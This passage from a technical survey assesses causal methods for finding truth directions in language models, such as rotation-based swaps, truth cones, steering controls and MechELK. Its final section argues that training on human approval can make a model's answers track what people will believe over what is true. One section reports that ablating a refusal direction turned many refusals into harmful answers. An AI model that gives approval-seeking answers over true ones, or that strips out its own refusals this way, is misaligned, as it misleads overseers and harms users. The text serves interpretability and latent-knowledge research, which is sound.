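2. Work out what the program would answer for the base if its variable had the value from the source. Here "true" replaces "false", so the answer should be TRUE.
3. Run the model on both inputs and record the activation at a chosen token and layer. Multiply each activation by a rotation matrix R, which expresses it in new coordinates without changing lengths or angles.
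4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish the base run.
5. Compare the model's output with the program's answer, and adjust R by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat for many pairs.

If u₁ to u_k are the directions that define the first k coordinates, the swap turns the base activation h_b into

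h′ = h_b + Σᵢ ((h_s − h_b)·uᵢ)uᵢ

where h_s is the source activation. With k = 1, this is the single-direction swap described earlier. The loss is

L(R) = −Σ log P(y* | base input, h_b replaced by h′)

where the sum runs over the pairs and y* is the program's answer. If the model gives y* a probability of 0.05 after the swap, the pair adds 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the program's.

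The rotation matters because a variable may be spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the sum is 0.60, so the output is "false". Giving this run the x₁ of the input (1, 1) should make the output "true". Copying the first neuron doesn't achieve this, because its value for (1, 1) is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. But rotating the pair of neurons by 20 degrees yields coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these turns the activation into the one for (1, 1), whose sum is 1.88, and the output is "true".

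DAS worked very well in small experiments. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. On the training pairs, the subspaces that DAS found for the two equalities scored 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for the best groups of neurons that a direct search found.

A subspace can score well on this test without storing the feature it seems to represent. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", and it also scored 100 percent. Geiger and colleagues then split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Later layers could compute the relation from these. Similarly, a subspace that flips a model's verdict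 on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" might store the city and the country but not whether the statement is true. A single direction has much less room to store both than the subspaces in BERT, which had up to 256 dimensions.

### Truth cones

Yu and colleagues, whose trained directions flipped nearly all the yes-or-no answers of some models, used a different objective. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and trained each direction v to minimize

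L = λ₁L_add + λ₂L_ablate + λ₃L_retain

- L_add is low if adding v makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
- L_ablate is low if removing the component along v makes the model answer "No" to true statements.
- L_retain is low if the intervention barely changes the next 30 tokens the model predicts for general instructions, such as requests to summarize a text.

The three λ values set the weight of each term.

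They also looked for whole sets of such directions. A truth cone consists of all the combinations Σλᵢbᵢ of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_k in which no coefficient λᵢ is negative. Every direction in the cone should affect the answers in the same way, so Yu and colleagues tested 64 random combinations from each cone. Their score is the share of correctly answered statements that the model answers wrongly after ablation. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding the directions. These are the average scores in percent:

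| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, five-dimensional cones still flipped nearly every answer. In the two smaller models, the larger cones contained many directions that did not work. Yu and colleagues label the first column as the difference-in-means direction. That direction already flipped at least 98.6 percent of answers, so training could do little better on this measure.

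Ablation had small side effects, changing four models' predictions on 200 unrelated instructions by an average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045. This is partly because Yu and colleagues trained for small side effects and rejected cones whose directions exceeded a divergence of 0.1. They also tried to find cones for sentiment and toxicity, but failed.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference in means captures only one part of a richer truth subspace, because in Gemma-2-9B only the first direction of each cone overlapped with the difference in means, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23. The other directions had a similarity of around 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the procedure probably forced the other directions to be perpendicular to the difference in means.

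These low similarities also cast doubt on whether the cones represent truth. True and false statements have the same average value along any direction perpendicular to their difference in means, so ablating such a direction doesn't change that difference. Ablating a direction with a similarity of 0.2 still leaves the difference at 98 percent of its length. The answers may therefore flip for a reason other than lost information about truth, such as a general push toward "No". The calculation isn't conclusive, because it applies to a single layer, while Yu and colleagues ablated each direction in every layer.

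### What an objective based on answers rewards

A model might contain a direction that represents "say Yes". Adding it would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and removing it would make the model answer "No" to true ones. This direction would satisfy the first two terms of the truth-cone objective just as well as a truth feature would. The third term is unlikely to exclude it, because requests to summarize or rewrite a text seldom require a yes-or-no answer.

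The example prompts Yu and colleagues list all ask for "Yes" when the statement is true, so the flips can't distinguish the two possibilities. When allowed to answer freely, the steered models sometimes wrote "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore affect more than two English words, but a general tendency to affirm or deny would produce the same result.

DAS has this weakness too. With the one-variable program for truth, the predicted answer after a swap is always the correct answer for the source. If the model labels the statements correctly, any feature that determines its answer can score perfectly, including a feature for the word the model is about to produce. Adding more statements of the same kind would not distinguish these features.

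Choosing the layer and token position with the largest effect can make the problem worse. Suppose a model first computes whether a statement is true, and a later layer converts this into a choice of word. After that layer, changing the truth feature may do nothing, while changing the feature for the word still flips the answer. A search for the highest flip rate would then select the word feature instead of the truth feature. Yu and colleagues found the strongest effects at the last token of the prompt, about 60 to 75 percent of the way through the layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, patching had identified a group of activations that already encoded the word "true", separate from the group around the statement's final period.

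Some trained subspaces represent the answer. One trained on arithmetic, discussed later, encoded the model's prediction. If a model bases its answers on what an informed person would believe, an objective based on those answers will also reward the human-simulation feature.

### Steering, swapping and erasing one signal

The output used for training doesn't even have to come from the language model. *The Confidence Manifold* applies three interventions to the signal that separates correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA: steering, erasure and DAS, which is meant to find how many dimensions carry the effect. But the three experiments measured different things:

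| Intervention | What changed | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations while the model wrote answers | The model's error rate |
| DAS | Stored activations | How well a classifier recognized correct answers |
| Erasure | Stored activations | How well a probe recognized correct answers |

Only steering involved the model's output. In the DAS experiment, swapping k coordinates between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer was supposed to flip the prediction of a classifier trained on those activations. The loss combined three terms:

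L = L_classify + 0.5·L_swap + 0.01·L_orthogonal

The last term keeps the k directions close to perpendicular. The best k was between 1 and 5 in all five models tested, so the study concludes that the causal effect occupies at most five dimensions. But this result applies only to the classifier. The language model never ran with the swapped activations, so the experiment can't show how many dimensions the language model uses.

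The number of dimensions also made little difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier scored 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using more than one dimension helped most in GPT-2, where it raised the score by 0.011. These scores measure classification, so they don't show how often swaps flipped the prediction either.

The steering results are more informative about the model, though the effects were modest and the controls noisy. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the learned direction improved the results by only 2.8 percentage points, while steering with a perpendicular control direction worsened them by 4.5. The study reports the 7.3-point difference as the specific effect, but more than half of it comes from the control. The study also scored each answer by counting the words it shared with correct and incorrect reference answers,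 which is a crude test of truth.

### Flexible maps can fit any program to any network

DAS only considers rotations, but the underlying idea would work with any reversible map φ. Researchers would apply φ to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to get back to an ordinary activation. This could find features that no single direction captures. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it would also remove any meaning from a perfect score. If φ can be any reversible map, every program that solves a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

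- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the program's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. If every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation. If every output is also reachable, the map can make each swap produce an activation that leads to the required answer.

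Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task, also studied in GPT-2 small, of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Their program had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, swaps produced the program's answer every time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave almost perfect scores throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task.

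This gives some reason to prefer linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive, but they could not justify the preference formally. They also noted that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. They recommend restricting φ to linear maps if there is independent reason to think the model represents the feature linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do this.

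The non-linear maps' scores also fell from near-perfect to poor when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for the inputs it covers, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

### Guarding against a lucky fit

Linear maps can also find effects by chance. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks with random weights and found that it failed when the networks were small, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large language model provides far more opportunities to find such chance effects. Makelov and colleagues' interpretability illusion, described earlier, also involved linear directions.

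Training only a few directions (a small k) makes it harder to fit chance patterns in the data, because there are fewer parameters to adjust. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a single direction has 4,096. However, one direction is still enough to represent "say Yes".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested two other safeguards on Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), using a version of DAS that also learns the number of dimensions. They told the model to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts. The two best-fitting programs, which checked the price against one limit and both limits, scored up to 0.90 and 0.86 respectively. Two programs that solved the task differently scored at most 0.70 and 0.72. At one location, replacing the trained rotation with a random one lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.53. This kind of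 comparison shows that training found something specific, but not whether the model normally uses it.

For a stricter comparison, the researchers trained subspaces in a LLaMA-7B model with random weights. The best score was 69 percent, about the same as the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer. Training had made "yes" or "no" more probable without distinguishing when each was right. It could also make "dog" and "give" more probable. The subspaces scored zero on all the tests with new inputs and instructions, and in another model with different random weights.

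The subspaces from the trained Alpaca model, by contrast, transferred well:

| Change after training | Best score |
|---|---|
| Different price limits | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.83 |

The change of answer words is the most relevant to truth. In the last few layers at the final token, the subspaces worked less well with the new words, which suggests that the model had begun to combine its decision with the word that expresses it. A truth direction that works only with "Yes" and "No" probably also combines the two. Successful transfer to new words is weaker evidence for a truth direction than failure is against one, because a feature for affirming or for human belief could also transfer.

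### Objectives with more than one requirement

A different remedy is to change what the training rewards. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, trained subspaces to change one fact about an entity while leaving others alone. Swapping the "continent" part of the activations for Paris and Tokyo, for example, should make Llama-2-7B place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Their loss for a target attribute is

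L = L_change + (1/m) Σⱼ L_keep,ⱼ

where the first term rewards the intended change, and the others penalize changes to each of the m remaining attributes. Ordinary DAS uses only the first term. When Huang and colleagues swapped along the subspace it found for a city's continent, the time zone changed 62 percent of the time.

Each method's score was the average of how often the target attribute changed and how often the others stayed the same. On prompts of a type not used in training, the combined objective scored 65.6 percent, compared with 57.3 for ordinary DAS and 50.9 for a probe-based method. On new entities, the scores were 60.1, 56.5 and 48.8, respectively. Every supervised method had difficulty separating some pairs of attributes, such as country and language.

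A similar objective for truth might require a swap to change the model's verdict without changing which city it identifies in the statement or the probability it assigns to the text. The objective could also include prompts in which "No" means that the statement is true. A direction that only makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would then fail, because the same swap would have to raise the probability of "Yes" in one format and lower it in the other.

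It is less clear what to require of the model's answers about other people's beliefs. A genuine truth feature should often change both the model's answer about whether a statement is true and its answer to "What would an expert believe?", because the model can infer from a statement's truth that experts believe it. Penalizing changes to the expert answer to exclude a human-simulation feature would therefore often penalize the feature the researchers want to find. Huang and colleagues could measure separation between attributes more easily because they knew which facts each swap should leave unchanged.

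Researchers could also add a term to the training objective for how well a probe restricted to the direction separates true from false statements. This would reject a direction along which true and false statements don't differ, even if ablating it flips every answer. It would not reject the diagonal direction in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, which both separates the statements and changes the output. It also would not reject a human-simulation feature when the labels agree with what informed people believe.

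Few of these combinations have direct evidence for truth:

| Training objective | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Change the verdict and preserve unrelated text | Yu and colleagues tested it on simple statements |
| Classify correctness and flip a classifier's prediction | *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on stored activations |
| Change one attribute and preserve related ones | Huang and colleagues tested it on facts about entities; untested for truth in these studies |
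| Change the verdict in normal and reversed answer formats | Untested in these studies |
| Change the model's own verdict and keep the direction decodable | Untested in these studies |

An objective could also include outputs other than a verdict, such as the conclusions a model draws from a statement. Subspaces trained on inferences, covered later, partly do this.

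## Comparing several candidates fairly

Experiments so far have given conflicting results on which kind of direction has the most effect. Difference in means did best in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests and worst in those of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. The directions that Yu and colleagues trained flipped nearly every answer, although they were almost perpendicular to the difference in means. Some of this conflict comes from differences in layer, intervention strength and output that have nothing to do with truth. To choose between candidates, researchers have to give each one the same chance to change the model's answers and set the rules before seeing the results.

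### A selection procedure

A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix the candidates. List them before any steering, and include rivals to truth, such as a direction for probable text and one for the word "TRUE".
2. Orient the signs. Point each direction so that true statements score higher than false ones on average.
3. Choose layers and positions. Search the same places for every candidate, using validation statements that played no part in finding the directions.
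4. Match the doses by a rule chosen in advance, and steer both ways along each direction.
5. Freeze all these choices and run new prompts, in more than one answer format.
6. Score the effects. For each statement, record the change in log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), then estimate the difference between two candidates' average effects with a confidence interval.
7. Check the winner on trusted labels that nobody used earlier, preferably for statements on which the candidates disagree.

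The last step is essential because the scores only rank candidates by their influence on the answers, so a direction for the word "TRUE" could easily rank first.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed much of this procedure for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models. For each behavior, Raj computed difference-in-means directions on one set of questions and chose a layer on a second set. Raj chose the dose that changed the behavior most without lowering the score on any of three general tests by more than a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then froze these choices and tested them on a third set of questions.

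Steering changed the probability of the target answer by almost the same amount on the new questions (0.124 on average) as in validation (0.125). The limits on side effects held up less well. With the 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 interventions passed both the behavior test and the general tests on new data, compared with 40 of 55 with the 3-point limit. Raj notes that the strict limit may reject harmless interventions because the estimates are noisy.

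The best layers were 35 to 52 percent of the way through the Llama and Mistral models but 63 to 70 percent of the way through Qwen2.5. Comparing candidates at one fixed depth could therefore favor whichever one happens to work there.

Raj tested only one kind of direction, so the study did not have to choose between candidates. A fair comparison of several candidates also depends on how many settings each was tried at. A candidate tried at 30 layers and nine doses has 270 chances of a lucky result, compared with one chance for a candidate tried at a single layer and dose. Training a direction for its effect already involves a long search, so only its results on new statements are comparable with those of the other candidates.

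If two candidates, A and B, point in similar directions, adding A also adds some of B, so researchers should also test the part of each that is perpendicular to the other. Similarity alone is a poor guide to shared effects. Across 1,176 measurements, Raj found a correlation of 0.29 between the similarity of two behaviors' directions and the effect that steering one behavior had on the other.

### Matching the doses

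The choice of dose can decide which candidate wins. Suppose directions A and B both have length 1, and the score log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) changes in proportion to any shift along them:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score per unit of shift | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of activations along the direction | 8 | 2 |
| Average gap between true and false statements | 4 | 3 |
| Effect of a shift of length 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
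| Effect of a shift of one standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Effect of a shift equal to the true–false gap | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With vectors of equal length, B has more than twice the effect of A. But a shift of 4 is two standard deviations along B and only half of one along A. A has the larger effect when each shift is one standard deviation, but B again has the larger effect when each shift equals the gap between true and false statements, because most of the variation along A is unrelated to truth.

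Shifting all directions by equal lengths shows how sensitive the model is to a given shift along each one. Scaling the shifts by standard deviation shows how much the ordinary variation along a direction affects the answers. Scaling them by the true–false gap is most relevant here, because it shows how much of the normal difference between answers to true and false statements a direction could account for. With this rule, the shift is also zero for any direction along which true and false statements don't differ on average.

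Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used a similar rule to switch models between languages, setting doses in multiples of the average distance between the two languages along the chosen direction. Inference-time intervention set doses in standard deviations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) warns that a classifier's vector can remain much shorter than the difference in means even after this scaling, so a weak effect may be due to a small dose. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that giving vectors from different data the same length removed much of the difference in their effects.

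The gap rule isn't neutral either, because it gives the difference in means the largest shift, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Sadeghi and Becker instead set doses so that all candidates disturb unrelated text equally, which makes their comparison a useful complement. A candidate that wins under both rules has a much stronger claim than one that wins under only one.

Large shifts are risky whichever rule sets their size. Raj divided the size of each shift by the average length of the activations at that layer, and this ratio correlated at 0.82 with how much steering worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text.

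### Controls

Steering a model along a random direction can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers how a model continues a story, tested one random direction and found that it lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high steering strengths. The learned direction had much larger effects, but testing one random direction can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

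Comparisons with few random directions have little statistical power. A candidate that is no better than a random direction still has a 1/(m + 1) chance of beating all m random directions it is compared with. That chance is 17 percent for five directions, about 5 percent for 20 and 0.5 percent for 199. When researchers test many candidates, layers and doses, they need a stricter threshold and therefore more random directions.

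The kind of random direction matters as well. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three:

- a vector drawn evenly from all directions, which shares only its length with the candidate
- a random vector within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most
- a vector computed from the candidate's own data after randomly swapping the labels within pairs

Raj also tested random directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text as much as the real direction did. All of Raj's controls had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the learned directions. In Srivastav's test on a small Qwen model, steering from English to Chinese made 99.4 percent of the characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made 2.7 percent Chinese.

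A positive control checks whether the test could have detected an effect. The simplest is a full swap of the activation at the same place. If the full swap changes the answer but intervening on a candidate doesn't, the place matters but the candidate may not. If the full swap does nothing, we learn little from the test about any candidate. Runs that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, are also worth including to catch programming errors. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes four of these alongside 32 random controls for each comparison.

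The tests for side effects should include tasks not used to choose the dose. Raj's interventions at the 3-point limit made one measure of text prediction 6.6 percent worse and lowered accuracy on math problems by 10.2 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop in math.

Finally, researchers have to check that the answers remain well formed. Srivastav reported accuracy both for all answers and for those in a valid format, which distinguishes wrong answers from garbled ones. Torop, Masoomi and Dy discarded a dose if it produced more invalid answers or if over 80 percent of the answers became the same option. The 80 percent rule would work for truth only if the answer format varied. Adding a real truth direction to every statement should make the model call them all true, so if "TRUE" were always the word for a true statement, the model would give the same answer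 every time and the rule would discard a dose that worked.

Varying the format also shows whether a direction encodes the answer's meaning or only its label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardized effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels and about zero after reversing them. The effect would have stayed the same if the directions encoded only meaning, and changed sign if they encoded only the label. The average near zero suggests that the directions encode both, or that effects cancel across models and behaviors.

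### Comparing correct and random endings

Steering can make the right answer more probable simply by making many words more probable. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiment with unfinished statements, described earlier, controls for this with a difference-in-differences test. They shifted the activation of the last word both ways along a candidate direction and measured the change in log probability for the correct ending ("Latvia" after "The city of Riga is in") and for random tokens of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

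β₃ = (Δ⁺_correct − Δ⁻_correct) − (Δ⁺_random − Δ⁻_random)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes after a positive and a negative shift. Suppose the positive shift raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and that of the random tokens by 0.3, while the negative shift lowers them by 0.6 and 0.2. Then β₃ is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The 0.5 is a general effect on all words, which a simpler test would have credited to truth.

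They set the dose at one or three standard deviations of each probe's scores. This matches the natural spread only if the direction has length 1, because doubling its length also doubles the standard deviation and so quadruples the shift. For each combination of model and dataset, they tested the five layers where the probe classified best and kept the one with the median effect, so that a large effect at one layer by chance would not determine the result. To compare combinations, they divided the size of β₃ by the residual variation, and they calculated standard errors that accounted for correlation among the four measurements on each statement.

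| Method | Effect at 1 SD | Effect at 3 SD | Clear effects at 1 SD | Clear effects at 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 7 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 28 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Truth and polarity directions (TTPD) | 0.329 | 0.411 | 32 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| Their own method (sAwMIL) | 0.350 | 0.439 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

A support vector machine is another kind of linear classifier. TTPD separates truth from whether a statement contains "not". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method, sAwMIL, searches every word in a statement for those that carry the truth signal. The confidence intervals for TTPD and sAwMIL overlap almost completely, so the test doesn't show which is better.

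Because the effect size ignores the sign of β₃, noise alone would give a positive average. The control tokens are random, so they seldom make a plausible ending. A direction that represents how probable text is might therefore distinguish "Latvia" from the random tokens without representing truth. Comparing "Latvia" with a plausible false ending, such as "Estonia", would be a stricter test.

### When a candidate has no effect

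A candidate may seem to have no effect because the dose was too small. For difference in means, tripling the dose increased the number of clear effects from 7 to 24 out of 48. The intervention may also have been at the wrong layer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied how models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it lowered the model's preference for refusing by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 for the corresponding direction at layer 16. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the preference by 6.01. Later layers may have compensated for a single removal, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the combined result doesn't show whether they did.

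They also removed a direction inside the part of the model that processes sound, again with no effect. They called that result uninformative because only 2 to 3 percent of the change survived the next processing steps. Erasing all of that part's output changed the preference by 4.7, which showed that the pathway was in use. Without such checks, they could easily have concluded that this part of the model doesn't matter for refusal.

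Even a large internal effect can leave the answers unchanged if the model starts far from switching. These are Foo and Lee's results for four models:

| Model | Original preference for refusing | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

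Ultravox would still clearly favor refusing after a change of −7.69. The sums are only approximate because the original preferences and the changes come from separate runs, but they show why researchers should measure the change in preference as well as the number of answers that flip. The opposite problem occurs when a model doesn't know the facts. If it scores true and false statements almost equally, a truth direction has hardly any gap to reproduce.

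A model can also represent a concept in a form that simple steering cannot use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes cases where steering along the difference in means has no effect because that direction doesn't line up with what the model's output layer reads.

A null result is convincing only if a positive control works at the same place and the confidence interval rules out any effect large enough to matter. The same standard applies to the steering failure described later, in a game with an ally and a rival.

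### When a candidate has the opposite effect

Behaviors tend to be easier to steer when their positive and negative examples form well-separated groups, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). But good separation does not guarantee that steering works in the expected direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that reliably identify a concept but suppress it when added. They found such directions for five concepts, including truthfulness, in attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. One direction in Qwen identified wealth-seeking answers with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but adding more of it made the model favor those answers less.

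They picked out three inverted directions for each model and concept, so the total of 45 doesn't show how common such directions are. They also did not establish what causes the inversion. One possibility is the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described. Suppose that s is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, that a head outputs a = s, and that the model answers according to 3s − a. The head's output separates true from false perfectly, but raising a from −1 to 1 on a false statement changes the total from −2 to −4, which makes the model more confident that the statement is false.

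To detect inverted directions, Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured whether later heads moved toward or away from the concept. The sign of the average response across later heads correctly classified 82 percent of 90 directions as normal or inverted. They then used this sign to correct individual heads' directions in inference-time intervention, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. One exception was truthfulness in Qwen, where ordinary inference-time intervention raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91 but the corrected version reached only 0.86.

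If intervening on a candidate truth direction reliably produces the opposite of the expected effect, the model does respond to that direction, so researchers shouldn't discard it as irrelevant. They can reverse its sign if they make that choice using validation data and confirm the effect on new statements. Choosing the sign on the test data would make some random effects look like successes.

An effect is harder to attribute to a direction if it doesn't reverse when the sign of the steering is flipped. When Raj's models wrote longer answers, steering either toward or away from hallucination raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A general disturbance of the model could explain both increases.

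### MechELK's causal verification stage

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, proposed using a causal test to find latent knowledge, meaning correct answers that a model represents but does not give. Their method has three stages:

- Locate: choose the layer where patching most increases the probability of the correct answer. There, find the sparse-autoencoder features that differ most between a prompt containing the correct answer and prompts containing wrong ones.
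- Verify: shift the activation slightly both ways along each feature's direction, and keep the features that make the correct answer more probable.
- Elicit: add the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their effects, and let the model answer.

The second stage uses the causal knowledge score

CKS = [P(y* | h + εv) − P(y* | h − εv)] / 2ε

where y* is the correct answer, v the feature's direction and ε the size of the shift. Park and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.15, so a feature passes if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.03. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer 82.3 percent of the time with the full method and 76.1 percent without the Verify stage. The stage also cut the rate at which the method wrongly detected latent knowledge from 24.3 to 12.7 percent.

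These results are weak evidence of latent knowledge because the method uses the correct answer, y*, at every stage. It selects features that make y* more probable, adds them, and counts how often the model answers y*. A feature that merely promotes the word "Paris" would pass when the answer is Paris, whether or not the model knew the answer. To test for this, researchers could run the method with a wrong answer in place of y*. If it elicited wrong answers about as often as correct ones, the score would measure how easily the model can be pushed toward a chosen answer.

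The formal argument has the same weakness. Park and colleagues define a model as having latent knowledge if some linear function scores the correct answer's activation above the others. With four possible answers and 4,096 dimensions, such a function almost always exists for any answer, including the wrong ones. They also argue that if a small shift makes the correct answer more probable, some larger shift will make it the most probable. This doesn't follow, because the probability could rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and then level off.

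Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7 percent for their method and 78.5 percent for contrast-consistent search, but the six results they list for each method average 83.4 and 74.0 percent.

The causal score could still be useful in a fairer design. Researchers would select features on one set of questions with trusted answers, then apply them to new questions without changing their directions or signs. They would use the correct answers to the new questions only to grade the results.

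## Why tests on answers can favour a model of human belief over truth

Even a fair comparison of candidate directions can pick the wrong one, because training determines what the model's answers depend on. If training rewards answers that people accept, a test that measures how interventions change the answers may rank a human-simulation feature, which represents what people would believe, above a truth feature.

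Training on human labels also creates this incentive. Christiano and colleagues write that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", so even rare mistakes in the labels could matter. Producing a billion labels without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion, which they thought might be achievable, but only at great expense. If only a few labels favoured the human simulator, researchers might find them by measuring how strongly each label influences training, and then check or discard them.

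### A toy model with truth and belief

Suppose that a model computes two variables for each statement. Truth, t, is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Expected human belief, h, is +1 if people will accept the statement and −1 if they will reject it. The model answers TRUE when the score

s = 4h + 0.5t

is positive, and FALSE when it is negative. The large weight on h stands for the effect of training on human approval, and the small weight on t for whatever direct influence truth still has.

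On some questions people can check the facts, so the model computes h from t and the two are equal. On others something misleads people, and h depends on how things look to them. These are the effects of flipping each variable for a false statement:

| Situation | What is flipped | Score | Size of change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are fooled | Nothing | 3.5 | – | TRUE |
| People are fooled | h | −4.5 | 8 | FALSE |
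| People are fooled | t | 4.5 | 1 | TRUE |
| People can check | Nothing | −4.5 | – | FALSE |
| People can check | h | 3.5 | 8 | TRUE |
| People can check | t, before the model computes h | 4.5 | 9 | TRUE |
| People can check | t, after the model computes h | −3.5 | 1 | FALSE |

When people are fooled, flipping h reverses the answer and flipping t has little effect. When people can check, flipping t before the model computes h has the largest effect, because it also changes h. Flipping t after the model has computed h moves the score by only 1.

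Which feature has the larger effect therefore depends on the layer and on the questions. If people can check a share q of the questions, flipping t at an early layer changes the score by 9q + (1 − q) = 1 + 8q on average, while flipping h always changes it by 8. Flipping t then has the larger effect only if q is above 7/8. For example, the average change from flipping t is 8.2 if people can check 90 percent of the questions, but only 5 if they can check 50 percent.

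Plain statements about cities are all checkable, so t and h always agree on them, and in late layers the difference in means contains both. Adding it to a false statement changes the score by 9, exactly as flipping t early does. Flipping h alone reproduces 8/9 (0.89) of the normal gap between true and false statements. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a result that high would have looked like good evidence for a truth direction.

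Ablation in late layers gives a different result. For a false statement that people can check, setting h to zero changes the score to −0.5 and setting t to zero changes it to −4, so the answer stays FALSE either way. Someone who counted flipped answers would conclude that the model needs neither variable. When a false statement fools people, removing h changes the answer from TRUE to FALSE, which is correct. Removing the variable that has the most influence on its answers could therefore make this model more accurate.

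### The argument in causal influence diagrams

The toy model assumes that training puts most of the weight on belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved when training has this effect, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of cause and effect that include an agent's decisions and reward. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

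In one of their examples, an agent predicts whether a piece of code is correct. The diagram has four main variables:

- Y is whether the code is in fact correct.
- D is the agent's answer.
- E is the evaluator's verdict on the code.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

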